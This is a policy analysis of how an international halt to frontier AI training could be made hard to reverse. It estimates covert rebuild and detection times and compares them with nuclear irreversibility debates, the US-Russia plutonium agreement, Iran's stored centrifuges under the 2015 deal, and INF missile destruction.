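Covert rebuilding would probably take longer because the state has to buy through intermediaries and keep its sites small. Suppose it takes 40 months and others find out in month 32. They then have 8 months of warning, even though the rebuild takes over a year longer than the open one. A state could also combine the two approaches by building a data center for permitted work, keeping its engineers in related jobs, and announcing its withdrawal only when chips were all it still needed. Others would see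 the withdrawal at once, but they would have 12 months of warning instead of 26.

A longer covert rebuild gives others more time to notice it and more time before it is finished once they do. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of detecting the project each month. The chance that they get at least a year of warning is then zero for a 12-month rebuild, about 51 percent for 26 months and about 88 percent for 54 months. A year of warning is less likely than this if construction becomes more visible over time, because others will tend to notice it later, and more likely if the most visible work comes first.

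The value of the extra time depends on the response. Diplomats and sanctions officials can use every additional month, but a rival that can only respond by rebuilding its own AI capacity gains much less. If both states need 26 months to rebuild and the rival starts when it notices in month 10, it finishes 10 months behind. The gap would be the same if both needed 52 months and the rival noticed at the same point.

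Detection can be slow even when the evidence is in public records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. Epoch AI published it in *Data Insights* in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended, though governments may have known earlier. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, which suggests that it considers their current methods insufficient.

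### Which inputs are measured

Only a few of the numbers in these calculations come from direct measurement.

| Input | Where the number comes from | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | Manufacturer's specification | Hardly at all |
| Utilization | Assumption based on experience with large runs | Within a factor of about two |
| FLOP used for frontier models | Company disclosures and outside estimates | Large for models whose developers disclose little |
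| Chips sold | Estimates of sales and shipments | Moderate |
| Hidden chips | Models and trade records | Fivefold to more than tenfold |
| Progress in algorithms | Trends across a small number of models | From almost none to hundreds of times a year |
| Time to build a data center | Satellite images and permits for existing sites | Moderate, but conditions after a halt would differ |
| Time to rebuild tools and fabs from nothing | Judgment, since nobody has done it | Years |
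| Time to detect and respond | Judgment | Months to years |

Even the FLOP figures for well-known models can be guesses. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* grades its estimates by confidence and marks several as speculative.

If a state withdraws openly, the main uncertainty is how long construction would take, and analysts can study how long companies take to build fabs and data centers today. For a covert rebuild, they also have to guess the number of hidden chips, the rate of progress in algorithms and the time to detection. Errors in these guesses could compound, because a state with more hidden chips than expected would also need less construction, which could delay detection.

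## What does "irreversible" mean in nuclear disarmament?

Governments that can't calculate rebuild time precisely could still agree to remove equipment in ways that are hard to undo. Nuclear diplomats have had a commitment of this kind, called the principle of irreversibility, since 2000, but they have never agreed on what it requires.

The principle belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 member states. Most members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have promised to pursue disarmament. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus.

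### What the treaty's members have promised

American and Russian negotiators used the idea of irreversibility before the NPT's members took it up. They applied it first to missiles and other delivery vehicles, and then to plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons, according to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The two governments wanted to ensure that neither would later undo its reductions (Mayhew, 2025).

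The NPT does not mention irreversibility. The word first appeared in a consensus document in 2000, when members agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament. Step 5 calls for irreversibility as a principle "to apply to nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures", but does not explain how to apply it. *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty* (2021), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for the other members, describes the commitments that followed. In Action 2 of a 64-point plan agreed in 2010, all members, including those without nuclear weapons, committed "to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency" when carrying out their treaty obligations. Action 17, which is more specific, encourages members to support legally binding verification of the "irreversible removal" of plutonium and highly enriched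 uranium that nuclear-weapon states no longer need for military purposes.

Members also report on how they carry out these commitments, but Norway and the United Kingdom found very few reports with any detail on irreversibility. France gave some of the more concrete detail. In 1996 it began dismantling the plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte that had produced material for its weapons. It put the total cost at €6 billion, of which it had spent €2 billion by its report to the 2015 Review Conference. The American, British and French reports also used the word "irreversible" for what they wanted North Korea to do. The United States and Russia described their own work on surplus plutonium and uranium at length without calling it irreversible.

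The 2026 Review Conference added nothing to these commitments. It ended on May 22 without a final document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). By then, negotiators had removed or weakened a passage on dismantling or converting the plants that make fissile material, the plutonium and uranium used in bombs. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that the unadopted document reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. However, Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), which compares the final versions paragraph by paragraph, finds that they merely "recalled" those commitments. The 2010 wording remains the latest that all members have accepted, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

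Even so, support for working out a definition has grown. Four states backed the statement on irreversibility in the UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. By the 2026 conference, the number of supporters had risen to 39, though the United Kingdom was still the only nuclear-weapon state among them.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

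*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), written for the London treaty-verification organization VERTIC, ranks disarmament steps by how costly and difficult they would be to reverse. It rejects the dictionary meaning of "irreversible", under which a step is either irreversible or it isn't. Even a state that has given up every warhead can rearm if it has the will and the resources, so the study suggests calling such states "unarmed" rather than "disarmed".

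How hard it would be for a state to rearm depends mainly on what it still has after dismantling its warheads. The left column of the table follows Cliff and colleagues. The AI counterparts are inferences.

| What an unarmed state might still have | What it would allow | Closest counterpart after an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Intact pits, the fissile cores of warheads | Direct use in new warheads | Working AI chips in storage |
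| Weapons-usable material in other forms | New warheads, once the state has shaped the material into pits | Processors and memory that nobody has yet packaged together |
| Plants that make the material or shape it into pits | Replacement of whatever the state destroyed | Fabs, memory plants and packaging lines |
| Warhead assembly plants | Joining pits to the other parts of a warhead | Data centers |
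| Missiles or aircraft that can carry warheads | Use of the finished weapon | None that is close |

The weights of a prohibited model don't fit in this table because they resemble an intact warhead, and Cliff and colleagues assume that the state has no intact warheads left.

Toward the upper end of Cliff and colleagues' scale, a state would destroy its pits, dispose of all weapons-usable material, whether or not it came from weapons, and eliminate or disable the plants that could make more. It would also eliminate its delivery vehicles or convert them to other roles. Cliff and colleagues expect that rearming would then be expensive and slow, and that other states would probably notice. Cost, time and visibility don't always rise together. A rich government might rebuild quickly by paying more, and a slow project in a tunnel might stay hidden.

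Elbahtimy later defined irreversibility more briefly as a quality of disarmament that limits a state's capacity to rearm. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish between irreversible steps toward disarmament and the irreversibility of a world that has already disarmed. A state might destroy a missile beyond repair and still have a factory that builds new ones. Similarly, a government that shredded its AI chips but kept its fabs could make more chips.

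The 39 states adopted a broader definition in 2026. In the Norwegian government's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, they describe a spectrum of technical, legal, economic, social and political measures meant to make rebuilding nuclear capacities as difficult as possible. A law or a strong public taboo could discourage a government from rearming. But once a government has decided to rearm, a taboo doesn't make a factory take longer to build unless it leads engineers to refuse to work there or suppliers to refuse to sell. In an AI halt, non-technical measures would mostly affect whether a state quits, while destroying equipment would mostly lengthen the time it needs to rebuild.

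### The dispute over 34 tonnes of plutonium

The United States and Russia tested the principle in practice when they signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in 2000. Each promised to eliminate 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium that it no longer needed for defense, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). American officials estimated that the two stocks together could make about 17,000 weapons, according to an AFP report in Energy Daily. That works out at about 4 kilograms of plutonium per weapon.

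The two governments planned to turn the plutonium into fuel for nuclear power plants. A reactor destroys part of the plutonium and changes the mix of isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights) in the rest, which makes it less suitable for weapons. The remaining plutonium is inside spent fuel so radioactive that workers can handle it only behind heavy shielding. A state would need a reprocessing plant to recover the plutonium.

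The United States later abandoned this plan because of its cost and chose to dilute its plutonium with other material and bury it deep underground. Russia objected that the Americans could undo this. Dilution doesn't change the plutonium's isotopes, so anyone who dug up the mixture and separated it chemically would have weapons-grade plutonium again.

How reversible a disposal method is depends on who might want the plutonium back. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the agreement as a way to keep surplus plutonium away from terrorists and prevent its use in more weapons. Burial protects well against terrorists, who could hardly excavate a guarded repository. It is less reassuring to a rival government, because the United States would own the repository and already knows how to separate plutonium. Burning the plutonium would leave the owner with more technical work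 to do before making a new weapon, though reprocessing can still recover some plutonium from the spent fuel. Both methods therefore belong somewhere on the scale that Cliff and colleagues describe, and disposing of equal tonnages under the agreement would not have made the two countries' rebuild times equal.

Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions of the United States". Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) reports that Russia also blamed the American change of method. Relations were already deteriorating, so the technical complaint may not have been the only reason.

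Russia left the agreement in 2025. Its lower house adopted the withdrawal law on October 8, the upper house approved it on October 22 and Putin signed it on October 27, so the formal procedure for leaving an agreement in force since 2011 took under three weeks. One obligation survives, because the 2016 decree that suspended the agreement also ruled out using the 34 tonnes of plutonium for weapons (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025). That offers some protection, but only as long as Russia keeps its word, and a president could presumably revoke the decree in less time than it takes to build a reactor.

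Parties to an AI agreement could have a similar dispute. Suppose one state shreds its chips, while the other removes the memory, smashes the circuit boards and stores the bare processors in a mine. The second state can claim to have destroyed working chips, but the first may suspect that the second will recover the processors and package them again. Negotiators could reduce this risk by naming an approved method for each type of equipment and testing in advance what a skilled team could salvage. They would also need a procedure for changing the method, since the approved one might prove too expensive, as the American fuel plan did.

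### If knowledge survives, is anything irreversible?

Most experts who defend the principle of irreversibility accept the main objection to it. As VCDNP acknowledges, people will still know how to build nuclear weapons, so a state with enough time and money could always rebuild its program if it was willing to endure the international backlash. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that the idea has acquired "an all but totemic importance" among advocates of disarmament. The essay answers Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares with a line from Joel that tells them to do the reverse.

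The 39 states concede that "nothing is ever truly irreversible". They argue that the capacity to develop nuclear weapons cannot fall to zero, but the weapons themselves can be eliminated for good. A state that wants them back has to make new ones, which takes material, plants and time. VCDNP likewise argues that disarmament can inspire confidence without being fully permanent.

The reply is convincing for nuclear weapons because most states that lack them are not held back by ignorance of the basic physics. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large plants, and a state that has scrapped its plants must build them again even if it kept all its documents. Written designs also contain only part of the necessary knowledge. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large social and technical system that could break down. Some of the skills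 in such a system exist only in the people who practice them.

The objection is stronger for AI in one respect. Knowledge of how to build a bomb can survive a disarmament agreement without making plutonium any easier to produce. Better training methods, however, would keep shortening the time a state with hidden chips needs to rebuild frontier AI.

Governments could also spend years looking for a perfectly permanent measure and do nothing in the meantime. The 39 states say that work on irreversibility is not a precondition for starting to disarm. Norway and the United Kingdom would apply irreversibility only at stages where it is practicable and desirable, and use other standards elsewhere. Parties to an AI agreement could follow this advice by storing chips under seal at first, when they may still want the option of reversing the halt, and destroying them once they trust the arrangement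 more. The drawback is that rebuild times would be shortest in the early years, when trust is lowest.

### Checking that a step is permanent

Cliff and colleagues argue that irreversibility is distinct from verification, though diplomats often treat the two as nearly the same thing. Inspectors can deter a state from rearming, since it knows that others will probably find out and respond, but they can't physically stop it. Chips sealed in a warehouse could be easy to verify and still easy to put back into use. If a government secretly melted its chips, their destruction would be permanent, but nobody else would have reason to believe it had happened.

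Inspectors can check a state's baseline declaration of nuclear material against its plants' operating logs, electricity use and shipping records. Scientists can also estimate how much plutonium an old plutonium reactor made over its lifetime from traces in its graphite. Demolishing the reactor and burning the archive makes rearmament harder, but it also makes the declaration harder to check. South Africa, for example, destroyed most of its technical documents on nuclear weapons before it disclosed that it had built any.

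States could ease this conflict by separating records of what was made and sold from records of how to make it. Inspectors of an AI halt would need serial numbers, sales invoices and the monthly output of each fab. They would have much less use for a fab's process recipes or the code that trains a model, so states could seal or delete these sooner. Some records fit both categories. A fab's log of defective wafers would help an inspector work out how many good chips left the building, but it would also help an engineer restart production.

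The parties could also finish the audit before they destroy anything that might serve as evidence. But the chips, plants and instructions would survive until the audit ended, so a state that quit during it could resume training about as fast as if it had never signed.

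## What did the Iran deal gain by storing centrifuges instead of destroying them?

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stored about 13,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, intact and under seal in a monitored hall. It also destroyed the core vessel of an unfinished reactor by filling it with concrete. Iran began to break the deal's limits in 2019, but the stored machines made little difference in the first year. Breakout time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, fell mainly because Iran let its stock of enriched uranium grow. Iranian engineers later built better centrifuges than most of those in storage.

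### Limits designed to buy a year

American negotiators were told to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), did this by limiting both the number of centrifuges and the uranium they would start from.

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, while weapon-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. Each centrifuge raises the share slightly, so engineers connect many of them in groups called cascades. Before the deal, Iran had 18,458 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and 1,008 more advanced ones at the Natanz and Fordow plants. About 10,180 of the IR-1s were running, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015).

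The text of the deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), let Iran keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed. For ten years, 5,060 could enrich uranium at Natanz. The other 1,044, at Fordow, could only make isotopes for medicine and industry or stand idle. The rest went into Hall B at Natanz, along with their pipes, valves and electronics, under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran finished moving the surplus machines out of Fordow in January 2017, as confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* (2017).

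Iran also had to cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, a reduction of roughly 98 percent according to the *Overview of the Iran Deal* from Senator Manchin's office. For 15 years, Iran could not exceed that limit or enrich uranium above 3.67 percent.

Iran could also use the stored IR-1s to replace machines that failed at Natanz, and it could not build new IR-1s until the reserve fell to 500. Keeping thousands of old machines therefore gave Iran a reason to leave its IR-1 production line closed.

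### How the limits added up to a year

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Lincy and Milhollin (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, estimate that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 SWU. Starting with 1,053 kilograms of low-enriched uranium takes only about 955, because most of the work is already done. An IR-1 had averaged 0.79 SWU a year, so:

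breakout time in years = SWU needed / (number of centrifuges × 0.79)

| IR-1s in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from enough low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000, the number running at Natanz in October 2015 | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104, the number the deal left installed | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060, the number the deal let Iran use for enrichment | 12 months | 2.9 months |

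On its own, cutting the number of centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 would have added 1.3 months to Iran's breakout time, and removing the enriched uranium would have added 5.2 months. Doing both added 10.4 months, more than the two gains combined, because fewer centrifuges then had more enrichment to do.

The one-year figure also depended on assumptions that experts disputed. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, estimates that one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU and uses an output of 1 SWU a year for each of the latest IR-1s. Both numbers are higher than Lincy and Milhollin's, but the differences cancel out, so 5,060 machines would still need about a year. Combining his output with their figure for the bomb gives nine and a half months, while combining their output with his figure for the bomb gives fifteen. According to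 another Washington Institute analysis, Iran used a lower output of 0.66 SWU, which would make the breakout time about eighteen months on Heinonen's figure for the bomb.

Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the US Senate that 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges would produce about 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month. To stay under the deal's 300-kilogram cap, Iran would have to keep diluting the surplus or selling it abroad, or stop enriching. Otherwise, it could go from 300 kilograms to the 1,053 needed for one bomb in under eight months, without reinstalling any centrifuges.

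### What the stored machines could have added

The calculation behind the one-year figure left out the machines in Hall B. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to suppose Iran would leave them there while rushing to build a bomb. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written during the negotiations, accepts that Iran would use them but argues that installing them would take time. Iran had added slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year. Centrifuges tend to break when crews install them hastily or carelessly.

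Iranian officials claimed they could move much faster. In July 2016 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the country could restore its former enrichment capacity within 45 days. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Heinonen considered this plausible because Iran had experience installing over 20,000 centrifuges and had kept the associated equipment.

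Breakout time depends heavily on how fast Iran can reinstall the stored centrifuges. Suppose it starts with natural uranium and 5,060 running IR-1s, and has another 12,000 in storage. Lincy and Milhollin's figures give a breakout time of about eight and a half months if Iran reinstalls 500 a month, close to its best past rate, and about four months if it has all of them running within 45 days.

The thousand or so advanced IR-2m centrifuges in storage needed far less installation work than IR-1s for the same output. Heinonen rates each at 5 SWU a year, so together they could do about as much enrichment as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. In *Implementation Day Report*, Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini estimate the breakout time under the deal at 7 to 13 months. The low end assumes that Iran reinstalled the IR-2m machines, and they challenged American officials to explain why Iran would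 not do so.

Storing the centrifuges did at least preserve warning of any attempt to use them again. The IAEA had seals and cameras on the machines and could visit Natanz daily, so Iran could hardly have reinstalled thousands of them unnoticed. Heinonen expected inspectors to detect an open violation within about two weeks, and the agency's board to take another week or two to act. If Iran tried to conceal its work, laboratory analysis of samples and follow-up tests could take three months or more. These estimates were for violations in general, and moving machines out of a monitored hall would be among the easier ones to notice.

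### A reactor core filled with concrete

Iran's second possible route to a bomb was plutonium from a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak. Brookings estimated that the original design could produce enough for one or two weapons a year. Under the deal, workers removed the calandria, the vessel whose tubes hold the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA (2016) verified that the calandria could no longer be used in a reactor. In return, the other parties would help Iran build a redesigned reactor that produced much less plutonium. Iran would send the spent fuel abroad.

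In January 2019, Salehi said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought replacement tubes before it gave up the calandria. According to Radio Farda, he said that only he and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had known about them. He was defending himself against hardliners who accused the government of pouring concrete into the reactor's core, so he had reason to exaggerate. Albright and Stricker, quoted in The Tower, worried that Iran might use the tubes to make a new calandria, which would violate the deal.

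Even if the claim was true, tubes were only one part of a reactor. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) cited common estimates that Iran would need several years to start Arak with its original design, and projected that enrichment would give Iran enough material for a bomb considerably sooner. The concrete caused only part of that delay, since the reactor was still years from completion when the negotiations began. Iran also had no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel.

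Inspectors had confirmed that one calandria was useless, but they could not tell from that whether Iran had undeclared spares. The centrifuge inventory had a similar weakness. The IAEA counted and numbered the rotor tubes that Iran presented, but according to Albright and colleagues it had no way to check whether Iran had declared them all.

### The restart after 2018

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in May 2019, usually notifying the IAEA before each step. The Arms Control Association interpreted these steps as pressure on the other parties to deliver sanctions relief, because Iran could reverse them and said it would.

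Estimates of Iran's breakout time fell quickly. The table is based on the Arms Control Association, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020), and Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2022).

| Date | State of the program | Estimated breakout time | Source |
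|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Iran is within the deal's limits | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| February 2020 | Iran has almost enough low-enriched uranium to skip one stage of enrichment | 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 | Institute for Science and International Security |
| April 2020 | 6,104 IR-1s are enriching uranium | At least 2.3 months | Wisconsin Project |
| June 2020 | Iran has 1,088 kilograms of enriched uranium and several hundred advanced machines in use | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
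| September 2022 | Iran has a stock of highly enriched uranium | Zero | Albright and colleagues |

The estimates for 2020 differ because they rest on different assumptions about the output of advanced centrifuges and about the uranium stock. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2020) reports that the stock was ten times the permitted amount by late August of that year.

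Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. Reaching even 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium, so very little work remained. In 2022 Iran also took down many of the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring devices. Inspectors lost this information when they would have had the least time to react to an attempt to build a bomb. The estimate of zero covers only the uranium, not a finished weapon.

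### How much of the restart came out of storage?

In mid-2020, Iran was enriching with just over 6,100 IR-1s, the number the deal had left installed at Natanz and Fordow. So Iran had probably not needed to reinstall any of the IR-1s stored in Hall B. It had switched the machines at Fordow back to uranium, which was easy because converting them to other work had left most of them unchanged.

In Lincy and Milhollin's table, going from 5,060 centrifuges to 6,104 cuts the breakout time from 12 months to 10. Adding enough low-enriched uranium cuts it further to 2.4 months, almost exactly what the Wisconsin Project calculated in 2020. Most of the time gained by the deal was therefore lost because the uranium stock grew, which destroying every stored IR-1 would not have prevented.

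Advanced centrifuges mattered more after 2020. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* describes a report from Albright's institute that found rapid deployment over two years, after a three-year lull under the deal. Stored machines can explain only the beginning of this deployment. The roughly 1,000 IR-2m machines in Hall B would fill about six cascades of the size Iran had used for testing, and Iran had to manufacture any more it needed. It also had to build nearly all of the newer IR-6 machines it used for production, since the deal had let it test the IR-6 only in small numbers. Stored and new IR-2m machines do the same work, so it is difficult to separate their contributions exactly.

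Iran could build these machines because its engineers had kept their knowledge and the deal allowed them to continue some research. The deal also permitted limited manufacturing of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges from the end of its eighth year. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) examined Iran's confidential plan for the deal's later years and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, even if Iran complied fully. Better machines could therefore have pushed breakout time below the one-year target even if Iran had destroyed its old ones, much as better algorithms would shorten rebuild time after an AI halt.

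Iran's capacity to make weapon-grade uranium was still increasing in August 2024, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Faragasso and Stricker, 2024). By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### What inspectors could check after the strikes

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran had been operating, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran probably lost far more centrifuges in the attacks than under the 2015 deal. But the IAEA did not verify the destruction, because it stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June.

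Inspections never properly resumed. According to the IAEA's report of November 2026, which appears in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Iran's president signed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, the two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and Iran declared that agreement void in November.

UN sanctions had returned in the meantime, in September 2025, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure that August. Under that procedure, old sanctions return 30 days after a complaint reaches the Security Council unless the council votes to keep them lifted. A permanent member can veto that vote but not the return of the sanctions.

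More strikes followed in a war that began on February 28, 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other nuclear site.

By November 2026, the agency could not establish where the 440 kilograms were or rule out that Iran had diverted them. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing started. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there were no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني»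 في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is useful evidence about known sites, but weak evidence about whether Iran has a small hidden plant.

Such a plant might be enough, because Iran would not need thousands of centrifuges if it started with uranium already enriched to 60 percent. The deal let Iran delay access to a suspect site for up to 24 days. Albright told the Senate in 2015 that Iran could probably move and disguise a plant with tens or perhaps a few hundred advanced centrifuges in that time, but would struggle to hide one with thousands.

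### Would destroying the machines have been better?

Destroying the stored centrifuges in 2016 would probably have delayed Iran little in 2019 and 2020. It could have caused a longer delay afterwards, because Iran would have lost a thousand IR-2m machines that were ready to install and would have had to build replacements. The gap between 7 and 13 months in the estimate by Albright and colleagues shows roughly how much time those machines would have saved Iran in a sudden dash. In a restart spread over several years, the delay from destroying them would have shrunk as Iran built new machines.

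The stored IR-1s were less useful to Iran than you would expect from their number. Reinstalling all of them at its past pace would have taken Iran around two years, and by then it could be making centrifuges with several times the output. When Albright's institute urged governments negotiating a renewed deal to have centrifuges destroyed instead of mothballed, it focused on the advanced models.

*Coming Up Short*, a post on the blog strategicsimplicity, roughly estimates that even if an agreement made Iran eliminate all its enriched uranium and dismantle every centrifuge, Iran could still produce a bomb's worth of uranium in six or seven months if it had replacement machines available. Destroying centrifuges instead of storing them would remove those replacements, provided that Iran had declared them all.

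It is harder to judge whether Iran would have signed a deal that required destruction. A Brookings article calls destroying the IR-1s "the worst thing that we could do", because Iran would have demanded a production line to replace machines that wore out. That legitimate production could have hidden the manufacture of centrifuges for a secret plant, which the author considered more dangerous than the monitored machines in Hall B. The author had helped prepare an American fact sheet on an earlier interim agreement, so the judgment is informed, but it also defended the policy the United States was pursuing.

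The argument applies only to the IR-1s. IR-2m machines could not serve as spares for them, and the deal allowed no IR-2m production during its first ten years. Negotiators could have asked Iran to destroy the IR-2ms and keep a reserve of IR-1s, which would not have required reopening a factory. Iran did accept some irreversible steps. It gave up the calandria and almost all of its enriched uranium, and at a pilot plant it removed the rotors from one cascade of IR-1s and injected resin into the pipes.

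But Iran received a modern reactor design in exchange for the calandria, whereas it was offered no comparable replacement for its best centrifuges. In return for limiting enrichment, it got relief from sanctions, which other states could restore in about 65 days even if they went through every stage of the deal's dispute procedure. Iran would have had to destroy machines that took years to develop for sanctions relief it could lose in about two months. The United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018 without using the dispute procedure.

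## How did the INF and New START treaties eliminate weapons?

Unlike the Iran deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both sides to give up weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side watched the other destroy its missiles, and they finished by mid-1991. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited long-range weapons but did not ban them, and it let each side alter surplus launchers instead of destroying them. Both treaties have since ended, and neither required the destruction of warheads.

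### How crews destroyed an SS-20

The SS-20, the Soviet missile that most concerned the Americans, carried three warheads and traveled on a large truck. The Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s. The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) sets out how to destroy each type of missile, and Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes how the work went.

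Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet government had to announce the place and expected dates of missile eliminations 30 days ahead. American inspectors gave 72 hours' notice before flying in, and Soviet escorts took them to the site, often the Kapustin Yar test range. Soviet crews could remove the nuclear device and guidance system from each missile beforehand, so the inspectors never had to see either.

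The inspectors then checked that the missile was an SS-20. Roland Lajoie, who led the agency at the time, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that the Soviet crew opened both ends of the missile's canister and his team took measurements.

Once the inspectors had recorded the type and number of missiles, the crew blew up each missile in its canister. The protocol also allowed the crew to burn the missile's stages. They had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any nozzles and casings that survived, and crush the front section that had held the warheads. The inspectors watched from a safe distance, went back to make sure nothing was left, and signed a record with a Soviet representative.

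The launcher took more cutting. Crews removed the mechanism that raised the missile and cut its parts in two, away from the assembly joints so that no one could bolt the halves back together. They had to cut only a piece at least 0.78 meters long off the truck, behind the rear axle, which probably left the truck usable. For the American Pershing II, the protocol required crews to cut the chassis in half.

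The treaty also let each side eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s. Launching a missile or burning a stage could also have served as a test, so the protocol barred the owner from fitting instruments to a stage before burning it and from collecting data from a launch, except for unencrypted signals needed for safety.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The table combines American figures from Harahan with Soviet figures from a chapter of his history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

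| Missile | Owner | Number | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II and Pershing IA | United States | 403 | Burning the fuel, then crushing the casing |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | 443 | Sawing in half |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Explosion, with 72 launched |
| SS-12 and SS-23 | Soviet Union | 957 | Explosion |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 | Cutting up |
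| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Cutting lengthwise |

Destroying the weapons did not take advanced equipment. The US Air Force sawed up about 40 cruise missiles and their launchers at a time while Soviet inspectors watched. Crews worked around the clock, usually over a weekend.

### Watching the factory gates

Inspectors also checked that factories did not replace the destroyed missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk in the Urals, where workers had assembled the SS-20. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

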